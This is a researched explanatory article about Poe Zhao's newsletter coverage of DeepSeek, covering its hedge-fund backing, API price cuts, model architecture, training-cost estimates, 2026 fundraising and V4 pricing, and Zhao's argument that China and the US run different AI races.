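# Poe Zhao's Hello China Tech coverage of DeepSeek and its low-cost models

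## Poe Zhao, his newsletter and DeepSeek's origins in a hedge fund

Poe Zhao is a technology analyst in Beijing who writes *Hello China Tech*, an English-language newsletter about Chinese technology companies. One of them is DeepSeek, an AI developer in Hangzhou that the Chinese hedge fund High-Flyer set up in 2023. DeepSeek became famous outside China in January 2025, when it released R1, a reasoning model trained to work through intermediate steps before it answers. R1 is also an open-weight model, so anyone can download its trained parameters and run it. Developers can instead pay to use it through DeepSeek's own servers. The price for this, called the API price, is usually set per million tokens, which are the units of text, often parts of words, that models process and generate.

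DeepSeek drew attention because it charged, and by its own account spent, far less than its American rivals, despite US export controls, which restrict the sale of advanced AI chips to China. Any explanation of how it managed this has to include High-Flyer, which paid for the chips and the researchers before DeepSeek had anything to sell.

### Zhao and *Hello China Tech*

Zhao founded two publications, Dailyio in Chinese and Hello China Tech in English, according to *Poe Zhao*, his author page at AI Frontiers, a web magazine that has published him. He writes about how Chinese AI, robotics, semiconductors and electric vehicles get from government policy and state funding to working supply chains and paying customers. *Hello China Tech*, an entry in Reletter's newsletter directory, lists him as Saipo Zhao, next to a notice telling followers that he is moving his Substack notes to an account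 under the name Poe Zhao.

Zhao addresses *Hello China Tech Podcast*, the newsletter's audio companion, to "investors, executives, and strategists". In the summer of 2025 he was selling a premium tier, regularly priced at $15 a month, that included two extra investment analyses a week. His topics suit that audience. DeepSeek is one of many companies he covers, and other subjects include Tencent's advertising revenue, a memory-chip maker's share listing and the rush of robotics firms to the stock market.

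Zhao has correspondingly little identifiable writing on DeepSeek. One article, "DeepSeek: Blueprint, Not Breach" (1 October 2025), has the company's name in its title. It covers a new programming language and Nvidia's continuing lead in chips, and Reletter marks it as open only to paying subscribers. In a free essay published on 12 February 2026, *China and the US Are Running Different AI Races*, Zhao (2026) compares the two countries' startups and names DeepSeek twice. Early that year, Liu quoted him in *China’s AI industry looks unstoppable in the race to best US rivals* on how far open models had cut costs for Chinese developers.

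Two episodes of the podcast, also free, touch on the company. The notes for 28 July 2025 mention a "DeepSeek breakthrough" in discussing the obstacles facing Chinese chipmakers. According to the notes for 18 August 2025, more than 60 central and more than 40 local state-owned enterprises use DeepSeek's model. The podcast is weaker evidence of Zhao's opinions than the signed essay, because its hosts go by the names Alex Chen and Marcus Thompson and the notes refer listeners to a statement on the use of generative AI in making the show. Since the newsletter appears several times a week, other issues probably discuss DeepSeek in passing.

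Zhao probably wrote about R1 with months of hindsight, so his readings of it should be judged as explanations rather than predictions. The earliest dated trace of Hello China Tech is its first podcast episode, dated 21 July 2025, six months after R1. The episode's notes refer to two newsletter articles, so the newsletter had already started. Reletter lists 62 issues, the newest from about October 2025. Zhao published twelve posts between 10 September and 3 October, or about one every two days. At that pace, 62 issues would take about four months, which puts the start around June 2025, though it could be earlier if he published less often at first.

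### High-Flyer and its 10,000 chips

The best source on the fund before DeepSeek was famous is an interview its founder, Liang Wenfeng, gave to the Chinese business publication Waves (暗涌) in May 2023. Yu Lili (于丽丽, 2023) introduced it in *The Madness of High-Flyer* as his first public interview in more than a decade in business.

Liang was then in his late thirties. He comes from Guangdong, earned two engineering degrees at Zhejiang University and, as Fortune (2025) reported, has never studied or worked outside mainland China. After university he rented a cheap place in Chengdu and tried applying AI to one field after another until he succeeded in finance. In 2015 he founded High-Flyer, a quantitative fund that uses computer models to pick its trades. By 2021 it had grown to 100 billion yuan, roughly $15 billion, and ranked among the four best-known funds of its kind in China. Most founders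 of the other three had worked at American or European hedge funds, but High-Flyer's team had not, and Liang told Yu that even he had started with no experience of quantitative trading.

The fund bought graphics processors, the chips used to train AI models, on a scale that puzzled outsiders. Liang said it started with one card and had 100 by 2015, 1,000 in 2019, and later 10,000. The 1,000 cards went into Firefly I, a supercomputer that cost about 200 million yuan. Firefly II followed in 2021, with about 10,000 of Nvidia's A100 chips, and cost 1 billion yuan. The A100s were the most advanced AI chips on the market, and *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites a Financial Times report that High-Flyer had more than 10,000 of them by mid-2022. The United States barred their sale to China that autumn, after High-Flyer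 had finished buying. According to a count Yu cites, at most five companies in China owned more than 10,000 such processors in 2023, and people in the industry commonly considered 10,000 A100s the minimum for training a large model from scratch.

CSIS gives a commercial reason for a fund to buy so many cards. Trading firms profit by acting on news a fraction of a second before others, so they can justify spending heavily on fast computers and unorthodox ways of running a data center. High-Flyer was among China's leaders in this work. Liang told Yu that trading alone would have needed only a few cards, and that the firm bought the rest out of curiosity about what AI could do. He compared the purchase to a family buying a piano because it can afford one and has people eager to play. He was hiring researchers at the time and had reason to tell the story that way. Still, the two explanations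 fit together well enough. The trading business explains the money and engineering skill, but doesn't obviously explain a machine of that size.

High-Flyer announced in April 2023 that it would build large language models, and in May it named the new organization DeepSeek. Its stated aim was artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with the full range of human intellectual ability. Liang ruled out applications and products for particular industries and promised "research and exploration". He filled the core technical jobs mainly with new graduates and people a year or two out of university, and said High-Flyer set no performance targets for its staff. He also expected to publish most of the results, so that even a small app could use large models cheaply. Price cuts made DeepSeek known in China a year later.

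Liang was less financially self-sufficient in 2023 than later accounts suggest. He said that DeepSeek's money would come first from High-Flyer's research budget, and that the fund could also redirect some of the hundreds of millions of yuan it gave to charity each year. But he called High-Flyer "one of our funders" and said that he was talking to others. DeepSeek began without venture capital partly because venture capital firms did not want to back a laboratory that put research first. They needed a way to sell their stakes and wanted products soon. In a later interview with the Chinese outlet 36Kr, which Fortune cites, Liang said that the bottleneck was access to the best chips, not fundraising.

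He also told Yu that "innovation is expensive and inefficient, and sometimes comes with waste," and pointed to how much money OpenAI had burned before its breakthrough. The remark is odd coming at the start of a company that became known for low cost.

### What the hedge fund explains

Zhao's 2026 essay never mentions High-Flyer. He cites DeepSeek's V3 model as an example of efficient design by developers who face scarce capital, scarce training hardware and price-conscious customers. Liang also complained about scarce hardware, but the point about capital fits DeepSeek poorly because, unlike other Chinese AI startups, it had a rich parent company.

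Other analysts have argued that the parent mattered. In *DeepSeek*, a discussion published by ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, one speaker said that nobody knows the route to more capable AI, so progress depends on trying out hunches. A researcher who has an idea at night and must wait two weeks for processors loses momentum, the speaker argued, but saw no such wait at DeepSeek, whose parent fund could pay for whatever it needed. The hedge fund thus supplied the freedom to experiment and, through the engineering habits that CSIS describes, some of the skill to do it cheaply.

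ChinaTalk's *Chinese AI in 2025, Wrapped* recalls early doubts that startups without "no-strings-attached hedge fund money" could repeat what DeepSeek had done. Then in July 2025 the startup Moonshot AI released its Kimi K2 model, and Z.ai, MiniMax and Alibaba's Qwen team followed. Alibaba has plenty of capital, but the other three had ordinary investors to satisfy. Their releases count against any claim that only a hedge fund's laboratory could build such models. They don't show whether one of these companies could have done it before DeepSeek, because all of them worked after DeepSeek had published its methods and shown that the approach worked.

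### Outside money in 2026

High-Flyer returned 57% in 2025, against an average of 30.5% for Chinese quantitative funds, and managed more than $10 billion, according to the news aggregator Aigazine. Aigazine put its yearly revenue above $700 million, an estimate based on standard hedge fund fees rather than High-Flyer's accounts. The gain came from a change in 2024, when High-Flyer gave up strategies that try to make money whichever way the market moves and simply bought shares, just before Chinese share prices rose. Its support for DeepSeek may therefore be less generous in a year when the market does badly.

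In April 2026, after this very good year, DeepSeek started to raise money from outsiders for the first time. Sun (2026) described the principles it was giving up as "no fundraising, no IPO, and no commercialization". The Information's *Deepseek* coverage reported on 22 April that Tencent and Alibaba were in talks at an initial valuation of more than $20 billion, which was modest by later standards. Lazarus (2026) reported on 19 May, in *DeepSeek and China’s AI boom are increasingly powered by state money*, that the first outside investment came from the Chinese government. Tencent, the battery maker CATL and a national AI investment fund also joined.

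The round came to $7.4 billion at a valuation of about $50 billion. Reports disagree on when it closed. TMTPost's *DeepSeek冲刺IPO，“AI四小强”的估值都要重算了*, a Chinese article on the company's plans to go public, gives May, while Sun still called the deal "close to being finalized" on 17 June. The terms were unusual. Jing Yang of The Information, who broke the story, said in Analyse Podcast's *How to Actually Read the China’s AI Ecosystem with Jing Yang* (2026) that Liang had put in two-fifths of the money himself and that the outside investors got no voting rights. Zhao puts private investment in all Chinese AI startups in 2024 at $9.3 billion. DeepSeek raised about four-fifths of that in one round, though much of the money came from its founder and the state.

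Fortune (2026) remarked on 23 July that DeepSeek did not really need the money, because High-Flyer could pay for years of research. Liang's own explanation for raising it was about people. At a mid-May investor briefing, which Tech Buzz China's *DeepSeek’s Bet That Efficiency Can Compete With Scale* quotes, he named his team's stability as the company's top priority and biggest risk, ahead of money or resources. He may have meant that a price set by outsiders gives employees' shares a value they can compare with a rival's offer. That would explain the first round better than the next, which began to take shape within weeks. By 25 July, Fortune (2026) had reported that DeepSeek wanted more funds for an expansion that included more computing capacity.

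In early October DeepSeek was raising at least $12 billion with Tencent's backing, according to Peng (2026), in *DeepSeek Raises $12B+, Manus Lands $500M After Its Meta Split*, and some reports put the figure as high as $15 billion. By 28 October a round of 100 billion yuan, about $14 billion, was complete, according to a passing mention in TMTPost's *当DeepSeek成为一种亚文化*, an article about DeepSeek's young fans. If High-Flyer earns about $700 million a year, even $12 billion is about 17 years of its revenue. So although the fund could support the laboratory that made R1, it could not have supported the one Liang was planning in 2026.

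Liang gave up little control in the first funding round, so DeepSeek kept, at least on paper, the independence from investors that others credit for its early work. A stock market listing would put more pressure on that independence, since public shareholders expect regular accounts and eventually profits. DeepSeek is aiming for the STAR Market, Shanghai's board for technology companies, and Fortune reported that it could list as early as the second quarter of 2027.

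## How DeepSeek cut its prices and what its models cost to train

DeepSeek released V2, its second-generation language model, in May 2024. The company charged 1 yuan per million input tokens and 2 yuan, about $0.28, per million output tokens. OpenAI was then charging $10 and $30 for GPT-4 Turbo, roughly 70 and 100 times as much.

China's largest technology companies responded within weeks. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, priced its main Doubao model at 0.8 yuan per million input tokens. Alibaba cut the input price of one of its models by 97%, to 0.5 yuan, and Baidu made two of its smaller models free. Lim (2024) wrote in *The race to lead China's AI sector heats up* that China's biggest companies usually fight off competitors with very low prices.

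### Engineering, subsidy or strategy

In a second interview with Yu in July 2024, Liang said that the price war had surprised him. He said DeepSeek had priced V2 at its running cost plus a small profit, because it wanted neither to sell at a loss nor to charge as much as it could. Its costs had fallen because its researchers were trying out new model designs, he explained, and he thought AI should be cheap enough for everyone. Winning users was not the main aim, he said. He described ByteDance as the first company to match DeepSeek's price with a flagship model. He said the big companies had models that cost much more to run, so they were now losing money on subsidies, as Chinese internet companies had done in earlier fights over customers.

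This account flatters DeepSeek, but figures the company disclosed in March 2025 support what Liang said about its costs. Li (2025) reported them in *LLM price war may lead to 'catfish effect'*, alongside the view of Zhang Tong, an analyst at the consultancy Gartner, that "low pricing doesn't mean losses." Over one 24-hour period, DeepSeek used an average of about 1,814 Nvidia H800 chips to serve its users. At an assumed rent of $2 per chip per hour, that came to $87,072. If DeepSeek had billed every token at R1's price, it would have taken in $562,027, for a profit of 545% on those costs. Its real income was much lower, since the app and website were free, V3 cost less than R1, and developers got a discount at night. Even so, R1's price was well above the cost of running the servers.

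Those costs don't include research, salaries or training. High-Flyer paid for these, so DeepSeek could charge a price that covered little more than its servers. Liang could truthfully say he wasn't selling V2 at a loss, even though the fund was subsidizing the laboratory that made it.

Zhao has no known article on the price war, which took place more than a year before the earliest dated evidence of his newsletter. He comes closest to explaining DeepSeek's low prices in his 2026 essay, which explains V3 through its engineering and attributes that engineering to scarcity.

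### Why V2 was cheap to run

A language model writes one token at a time. For each token, the chips do arithmetic with the model's parameters and look back over the earlier text. DeepSeek lowered the cost of both steps.

V2 needs less arithmetic because it uses a design called mixture of experts. In a conventional "dense" model, every token passes through all the parameters. V2 has 236 billion parameters but uses only 21 billion, about 9%, for any one token, as Mohanty (2025) explains in *The DeepSeek Series*. Most of a model's parameters sit in feed-forward layers, which process each token separately after the model has combined it with information from the surrounding text. DeepSeek split these layers into many small networks, the experts. For each token, the model scores how well each expert suits it, sends it to the six with the highest scores and combines their outputs. A few shared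 experts also process every token, so that the specialized ones don't all have to learn the same common patterns.

This design reduces computation but not memory use. All 236 billion parameters must stay in memory, spread over several chips, because the next token may need any of them. The design is therefore most economical for a company with enough users to keep all the experts busy. If too many tokens go to the same few experts, some chips fall behind while others sit idle. DeepSeek addressed this in V2 by penalizing uneven use during training and limiting the number of chips whose experts each token could use, which also reduced traffic between chips. Too strong a penalty makes a model worse, so for V3 DeepSeek mostly replaced it with a simpler correction. After each training step, the system slightly lowers the selection scores of overloaded experts and raises those of underused ones.

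The other saving was in memory. For each token in a text, a model computes two lists of numbers: a key, which helps determine how relevant that token is to later ones, and a value, which holds the information to take from it. The model stores these lists in a KV cache so that it doesn't have to compute them again for every new token, but the cache grows with the text and takes up memory that could serve other users. Models run many copies of this mechanism in parallel, called attention heads, and earlier designs saved memory by keeping fewer sets of keys and values for them. According to *A Review of DeepSeek Models' Key Innovative Techniques* (2025), those designs performed worse than models with the full set.

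DeepSeek's alternative, multi-head latent attention, compresses the keys and values. The model multiplies its internal representation of each token by a learned matrix to produce a much shorter list of numbers. It stores only that list and a second short one for the token's position, then uses other learned matrices to rebuild the keys and values for every head when it needs them.

The dimensions in the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) show how much this saves. V3 has 128 heads with 128 numbers each, so a full cache would hold 2 × 128 × 128 = 32,768 numbers per token in every layer. V3 instead stores 576 numbers, 512 for the compressed list and 64 for position, which is less than 2% of the full cache.

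In its V2 paper, DeepSeek compared the model with its previous large model, a dense one that already shared keys and values between heads. V2's cache was 93.3% smaller, and its maximum output speed was 5.76 times as high. Since a chip costs the same per hour however many tokens it produces, this speedup cuts the cost per token by more than four-fifths. That makes Liang's claim that new model designs had lowered DeepSeek's costs plausible.

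### The $5.6 million training run

DeepSeek used both designs again in V3, which it released in December 2024 with 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of them active for each token. It trained the model on 2,048 H800s, which Nvidia made for China with slower connections between chips than its standard version. To compensate, DeepSeek had the chips exchange data while they were calculating. DeepSeek also did much of the arithmetic with 8-bit numbers, which take half the memory of the usual 16-bit ones.

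DeepSeek calculated the cost by multiplying the number of GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one graphics processor running for one hour) by an assumed rental price of $2 each.

| Stage of V3's training | H800 GPU-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training on 14.8 trillion tokens | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Extension to longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Post-training | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
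| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

Pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text, took 180,000 GPU-hours per trillion tokens and accounted for almost all of the training cost. Post-training, which teaches the model to answer requests well, cost almost nothing by comparison. All the training together would take about 57 days with all 2,048 chips running.

This figure is a final-run cost, the estimated compute cost of the run that produced the model. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* states that the figure excludes earlier research and trial experiments on architectures, algorithms and data. It also excludes salaries, the cost of serving users and the purchase price of DeepSeek's cluster. The $2 rate covers only the time V3 used the chips, as if DeepSeek had rented them.

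The total probably also omits the cost of training a model in DeepSeek's R1 series, which had not yet been released. DeepSeek used material from that model to teach V3 to reason during post-training. The 5,000 GPU-hours listed for post-training are far too few to have covered training the R1-series model as well, judging by the figures DeepSeek later gave for R1.

### R1's $294,000

During the share sell-off of January 2025, many commentators quoted $5.6 million as the cost of R1, but that was the figure for V3. DeepSeek put R1's cost at $294,000 in September 2025, when *Nature* published the company's paper on the model. This covered 147,000 GPU-hours at the same assumed rate of $2 an hour. R1-Zero, an experimental version that learned to reason purely by trying problems and receiving rewards for correct answers, took 101,000 of those hours. R1 itself took 41,000, and preparing training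 data took the other 5,000.

R1 cost so little to train because DeepSeek had already paid to train its base model. Mohanty points out that R1 and R1-Zero have the same architecture as V3 and start from its pre-trained parameters. The $294,000 covered only the further training that turned this base model into a reasoning model. A company without a base model would also have to spend the $5.566 million that V3 cost before post-training, for a total of about $5.86 million.

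### Why $5.6 million and $1.6 billion can both be right

Skeptics suspected that DeepSeek had used far more computing power than it admitted. Outsiders can check this roughly, because a model's size and the amount of text it is trained on largely determine how much arithmetic the training takes. A common rule of thumb is six operations per active parameter per token. For V3, that gives 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. Over the reported pre-training hours, each chip would have averaged some 340 trillion operations per second, about a third of the H800's theoretical peak with 16-bit numbers. That is an ordinary rate for a large training run, so the reported hours are plausible without a secret breakthrough or hidden chips.

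*LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) gets a similar result with its own formulas, which predict 2.5 million GPU-hours, about a tenth fewer than DeepSeek reported. It estimates the cost at only $2.9 million, mainly because it assumes a lower price for computing. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the computing used for AI models, also examined DeepSeek's claim and found misreporting implausible.

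V3 was cheap to train for reasons that other developers already understood. Meta reported using 30.8 million GPU-hours to train Llama 3.1 405B, a dense model that it released in July 2024 and trained on a similar amount of text. That is about 11 times V3's total, and Llama also has about 11 times as many active parameters (405 billion, compared with 37 billion). The two training runs differed in other ways, so the match is partly luck, but it suggests that mixture of experts accounts for most of the gap.

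In January 2025, the research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that DeepSeek's servers had cost about $1.6 billion. It counted around 50,000 chips of the same generation as the H800, which DeepSeek shared with the hedge fund High-Flyer. This estimate and the $5.6 million figure can both be true, though people often treat them as contradictory. The larger figure covers servers that last for years and are also used to run experiments, serve users and do the hedge fund's work. SemiAnalysis accepted that the V3 run could have cost about $6 million, but objected to treating that as the cost of the whole enterprise.

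SemiAnalysis's estimate works out to roughly $32,000 per chip, including each chip's share of the server. At that price, the 2,048 chips used to train V3 would have cost about $65 million to buy, and the training took less than two months. The smaller figure, for the training run alone, is the better guide for a team that already has the training method and wants to rent chips to repeat the run. A team that wanted to develop the method itself would need a budget closer to SemiAnalysis's figure. That figure is also much less certain, because it depends on an outside count of DeepSeek's chips, whereas anyone can check the training hours against V3's published size.

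Zhao's description of V3 as an efficient design holds up well against this evidence because it depends on GPU-hours, not DeepSeek's total spending. A lack of capital still doesn't explain that efficiency well. Even if SemiAnalysis's estimate were several times too high, DeepSeek would have had access to hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of servers.

### V4's prices in 2026

DeepSeek's V4, launched in April 2026, faced much stronger competition than V3 had. Fortune (2026) noted that Alibaba, Moonshot AI, MiniMax and Knowledge Atlas, the company behind Z.ai, had all released high-performing open models of their own. V4 came in two versions, V4-Pro and the smaller, cheaper V4-Flash. According to Caixin (2026), V4-Pro was the world's largest open-weight model, with 1.6 trillion parameters. DeepSeek offered V4-Pro at a temporary 75% discount, which it made permanent on 22 May. Semafor put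 the resulting price at less than a tenth of OpenAI's.

Analysts gave several reasons for the cut. Wang Peng, a researcher at the Beijing Academy of Social Sciences, told China Daily that DeepSeek's cost advantage came from a redesigned architecture, not from spending heavily on subsidies. He also mentioned cheaper Chinese chips. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek to Make 75% Discount on Flagship V4-Pro AI Model Permanent* also cited better engineering, which let DeepSeek spread its fixed costs over more users, but described the cut as a deliberate attempt to get developers to build on DeepSeek's platform. Two Taiwan-based experts quoted by Semafor saw a bet common to many Chinese industries, in which companies sell a good enough product so cheaply that rivals cannot keep charging a premium. V4-Pro fitted that description, since the testing firm Vals AI ranked it ninth in the world in May,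 according to Caixin.

The permanent price lasted less than twelve weeks. On 13 August DeepSeek released the official version of V4-Pro and raised its prices by as much as 1,100%, as Caixin's *Tech Brief (Aug. 14)* (2026) reported. It also started charging more at peak times, 9 a.m. to noon and 2 p.m. to 6 p.m. in Beijing. The peak rates were 9 yuan per million tokens for new input and 27 yuan for output. The 1,100% rise was for cached input (text that the servers have kept from an earlier request and don't need to process again), which went from 0.025 to 0.3 yuan.

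Engineering alone cannot explain this reversal, because a model's architecture doesn't become several times more expensive to run over a summer. Higher prices during office hours suggest DeepSeek had more demand than its chips could handle, which would fit with its efforts that summer to raise money for more computing capacity. It may also have set the May price low to attract developers, as Yicai Global argued, and then decided it had attracted enough. Either way, strategy and capacity affected V4-Pro's price at least as much as the cost of running it did.

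V4-Flash stayed much closer to DeepSeek's original pricing. The software developer Simon Willison listed the 31 July version at $0.14 per million input tokens and $0.27 per million output tokens, and thought it might be the best-value model then available. The independent tester Artificial Analysis ranked it above MiniMax's M3, although M3 has 428 billion parameters and V4-Flash has 304 billion. In the last week of May, an earlier version had been the most used model on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models.

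In dollars, these prices are almost exactly what DeepSeek charged in May 2024 for V2, a far less capable model. V4-Pro's output cost more than 13 times as much at peak hours as V2's had. Zhao published his essay two months before V4 appeared, and the price-conscious customers he describes are an obvious market for V4-Flash. By August, DeepSeek was evidently betting that some customers would pay a good deal more for V4-Pro.

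## The reaction to R1 and what Zhao thinks DeepSeek shows about Chinese AI

DeepSeek published V3 and the $5.6 million figure in the last week of December 2024. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, called it a "joke of a budget", as Fortune recalled, but investors took little notice. DeepSeek released R1 on 20 January 2025. By 27 January, according to CSIS, DeepSeek's iPhone app had passed ChatGPT as the most downloaded free app in Apple's US store. That day Nvidia's shares fell 17% and the company lost about $589 billion in market value, the largest one-day loss in stock market history at the time. CSIS puts the loss at more than $600 billion.

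Investors had valued Nvidia on the expectation that AI developers would buy more of its chips every year. R1 matched the quality of OpenAI's reasoning model o1 at a 90% lower price, according to Stanford FSI's *Taking Stock of the DeepSeek Shock*. If a small Chinese company could do that on a tiny budget, using chips that Nvidia had weakened for export, American companies might need far fewer chips than they had planned.

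This inference treated the cost of one training run as the cost of competing with OpenAI, and assumed that people wouldn't use much more AI once it became cheaper. Kurz (2025), a credit analyst at S&P Global, raised the usual objection to the second assumption, the Jevons paradox. The economist William Stanley Jevons observed in 1865 that Britain burned more coal after steam engines became more efficient, because people found new uses for cheaper power. If each AI answer needs a tenth of the chip time, total demand for chips rises only if people ask for more than ten times as many answers. That may not happen, and Kurz wrote only that efficient models could lead to more sophisticated ones that need more powerful chips. But R1 was itself an example of how demand can grow, since its long intermediate steps take more chip time per answer than V3 needs.

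Later events have mostly supported Kurz's objection. Nvidia's shares rose about 9% the next day, recovering a little under half of the loss. In February 2025 Alibaba announced a three-year plan to spend 380 billion yuan, about $53 billion, on AI infrastructure. A year later, The Information reported that Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent had ordered hundreds of thousands of Huawei chips so they could sell DeepSeek's next model through their cloud services. In that case, a cheap and efficient model increased demand for chips.

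### How Americans and Chinese read the news

Many Americans treated R1 as a national challenge. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen called it "AI's Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that shocked the United States in 1957. The Columbia Journalism Review found that much of the press covered DeepSeek in the same geopolitical terms. Fortune (2025) pointed out that DeepSeek was not China's only source of new models. On the day of the sell-off, Alibaba's Qwen team released Qwen2.5-VL, which could operate apps on a phone or computer.

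The Chinese press was delighted. In a survey of Chinese opinion on 28 January, ChinaTalk quoted China Daily on the "historical moment" when a Chinese model overtook ChatGPT in the United States. Daily Economic News cited AI experts who thought China had caught up. ChinaTalk was more concerned with what DeepSeek lacked, and suggested that a partnership with ByteDance could give its researchers "orders of magnitude more compute". Investors in New York were selling Nvidia because DeepSeek seemed to need so few chips, but Liang had named chips as his main constraint and wanted many more.

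Zhao doesn't discuss the sell-off or R1 in his AI Frontiers essay, published a year later, but he credits DeepSeek with lowering what Chinese companies could charge consumers. He writes that after "DeepSeek's free-tier disruption", Baidu dropped its subscription and made its Ernie 4.0 model free in the spring of 2025. Chinese consumers now expect to pay nothing for a chatbot. DeepSeek was probably only part of the reason, because ByteDance's Doubao, as Zhao notes, had been free since its launch, and Baidu would have struggled to keep charging for Ernie anyway.

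### TileLang and Nvidia's moat

In the standfirst of "DeepSeek: Blueprint, Not Breach", dated 1 October 2025, Zhao says that China's AI industry is rallying around a new programming language, "but Nvidia's moat remains intact." The language is almost certainly TileLang, which researchers at Peking University developed. Two days earlier, DeepSeek had released an experimental model, V3.2-Exp, with some of its low-level code written in TileLang. The Chinese chipmakers Huawei and Cambricon announced the same day that their chips could run it.

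Liang had called for something like this in July 2024. In an interview quoted by Stanford FSI, he said Nvidia owed its position to a community of Western companies and developers, and that the Chinese AI industry needed to build a similar ecosystem. The most important part of Nvidia's ecosystem is CUDA, its software for programming its chips. ChinaTalk's *Can Huawei Take On Nvidia's CUDA?* explains that CUDA comes with a large set of ready-made libraries, works closely with the standard machine learning tools and runs only on Nvidia's processors. A company that switches to Huawei therefore has to replace years of software as well as the chips.

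TileLang and CUDA differ in how much of the work they leave to the programmer. Suppose a model has to multiply two tables of numbers, each with 4,096 rows and columns. The chip has a large, slow memory and a small, very fast one, and it wastes most of its time if it fetches each number from slow memory every time it needs it. Programmers therefore divide the result into square blocks called tiles, for example 1,024 tiles of 128 by 128 numbers. To compute one tile, the chip copies a small block of each table into fast memory, multiplies the two blocks, adds the result to a running total and moves on to the next pair. It uses each copied number 128 times before discarding it.

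In CUDA, the programmer traditionally spells out how to do this. A graphics processor runs thousands of small sequences of instructions, called threads, at once. The programmer decides which thread copies which numbers, how to arrange the numbers in memory and when threads must wait for one another. In TileLang, the programmer describes the operations on whole tiles, and the compiler, which translates code into instructions for the chip, works out most of the rest. According to China AI Dispatch, a newsletter on Chinese AI, a much shorter TileLang program can replace more than 500 lines of CUDA code.

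This helps Chinese chipmakers because the description of the tiles doesn't have to mention Nvidia's hardware. If Huawei supplies a compiler for its chips, DeepSeek can write a program once and, with some adjustment, run it on both Nvidia's and Huawei's processors. Huawei then doesn't have to persuade every developer to learn its programming tools.

This probably leaves most of Nvidia's advantage in place. TileLang also works on Nvidia's chips, so it makes them easier to program too. A program that runs on two chips won't necessarily run fast on both, since speed depends on how well each compiler uses the hardware. When DeepSeek released V3.2-Exp, it recommended the TileLang code for research and published separate CUDA code for high performance. OpenAI had released Triton, another tile-based language, in 2021, and Nvidia continued to dominate the market even though its American rival AMD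 supported Triton.

China AI Dispatch goes further and credits TileLang with forcing Nvidia to release a competing product in under twelve months. That seems doubtful, given how long Triton had been around. If Nvidia did copy the approach, it also showed that it could offer its existing customers the same convenience.

Software is also only part of Nvidia's lead. ChinaTalk cites the analyst Doug O'Laughlin, who describes a "three-headed hydra" of chips, networking and software. A programming language addresses only the software. The notes to Zhao's podcast for 21 July 2025 describe two "walls" facing Chinese chipmakers, software and access to advanced manufacturing. The hosts expected the market to split, with Nvidia serving customers who need high performance and Chinese companies supplying state bodies that care most about security.

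TileLang doesn't address manufacturing, which Epoch AI thinks is probably the more important obstacle. Developers trained more than 90% of the 130 notable Chinese language models in Epoch's data from 2017 to 2024 on Western hardware, mainly because China couldn't make enough AI chips.

However, Nvidia could keep its technical lead and still lose business in China. In the standfirst to an article of 19 September 2025, Zhao listed chip bans by the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, as part of a push for independence in AI. If Beijing tells companies not to buy Nvidia's chips, Nvidia loses those sales even if its chips and software are better.

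### Two AI races

Zhao's fullest account of Chinese AI is the essay *China and the US Are Running Different AI Races*. He argues that startups in the two countries make different products because they have different amounts of money and different customers.

American AI startups received about $109 billion in private investment in 2024, roughly 12 times as much as Chinese ones. Zhao concludes that Chinese government support makes up only part of the difference. A national chip fund has 344 billion yuan in registered capital, and some local governments pay up to 80% of a company's cloud computing costs. But he cites Georgetown University research showing that China's state investment funds have historically paid out only about half of the money committed to them.

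American startups can also sell AI subscriptions at $10 or $20 a month to well-paid workers who save time with them. Chinese consumers expect the same services for free, and Chinese companies buy little software. Zhao calculates that the United States spends $2,284 a year on software per employed person, about 27 times China's $84. Many Chinese startups therefore sell to institutions and include installation, customization and responsibility for the results in the price.

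Zhao says Chinese companies have adapted by making models that cost little to run, looking for customers abroad, and designing chips for running models rather than for training them. His examples are V3, for its low cost, and MiniMax, which earns more than 70% of its revenue overseas. He also thinks these pressures push companies to use AI sooner. He reports that 67% of Chinese industrial firms use AI in production, compared with 34% of similar American firms. He attributes the gap to Chinese firms' willingness to adapt open models instead of waiting for better ones, lighter compliance rules, and suppliers who sell complete systems.

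Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* makes a similar case, contrasting China's approach with an American obsession with reaching artificial general intelligence first. DeepSeek only partly fits this contrast. Its design choices resemble those of the Chinese startups Zhao describes, but its business resembled an American research laboratory's. Zhao writes that American startups "raise huge capital, buy time, push the frontier", which is close to what Liang did with High-Flyer's money.

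DeepSeek probably supports Zhao's argument mainly through the companies that use its models. He says Chinese firms adapt open models to immediate problems, and DeepSeek supplies such models for free. A factory can benefit from R1 without buying anything from DeepSeek.

The evidence for faster adoption is weaker than the evidence on capital. A camera that checks welds for defects counts as AI in production but doesn't need a language model, so the 67% figure can't show how much DeepSeek helped. Zhao also compares JD Logistics, which offers 12-hour delivery in core Chinese cities, with Amazon, which takes one or two days. Dense cities, nearby warehouses and cheap couriers could explain much of the difference.

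Zhao gave readers a way to check his argument in February 2026. He wrote that if the efficiency gains were real, the cost of a useful task should fall steadily over the next 6 to 12 months, and API discounts would reflect this. V4-Flash supports him, since it offered far more capability than V2 at almost the same price. V4-Pro's price rise in August fits his prediction less well, though API prices are an unreliable measure of efficiency when demand exceeds the supply of chips.

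### V4 on Huawei's chips

Zhao wrote both pieces before DeepSeek released V4 on 24 April 2026, so the model is a useful test of them. Within hours, Huawei said in a livestream that its newest AI chips, the Ascend 950PR and 950DT, already supported V4, according to Chow and Chen's *Huawei, DeepSeek strengthen China’s AI self-reliance with collaboration on V4 model*. TrendForce's *Huawei Ascend, Cambricon and Hygon Completed Day 0 Adaptation to DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that three more Chinese chipmakers, Cambricon, Hygon and Moore Threads, had adapted it to their chips the same day. Customers can therefore try a new model on Chinese hardware immediately, but same-day support doesn't show how fast the model runs or how many chips are available.

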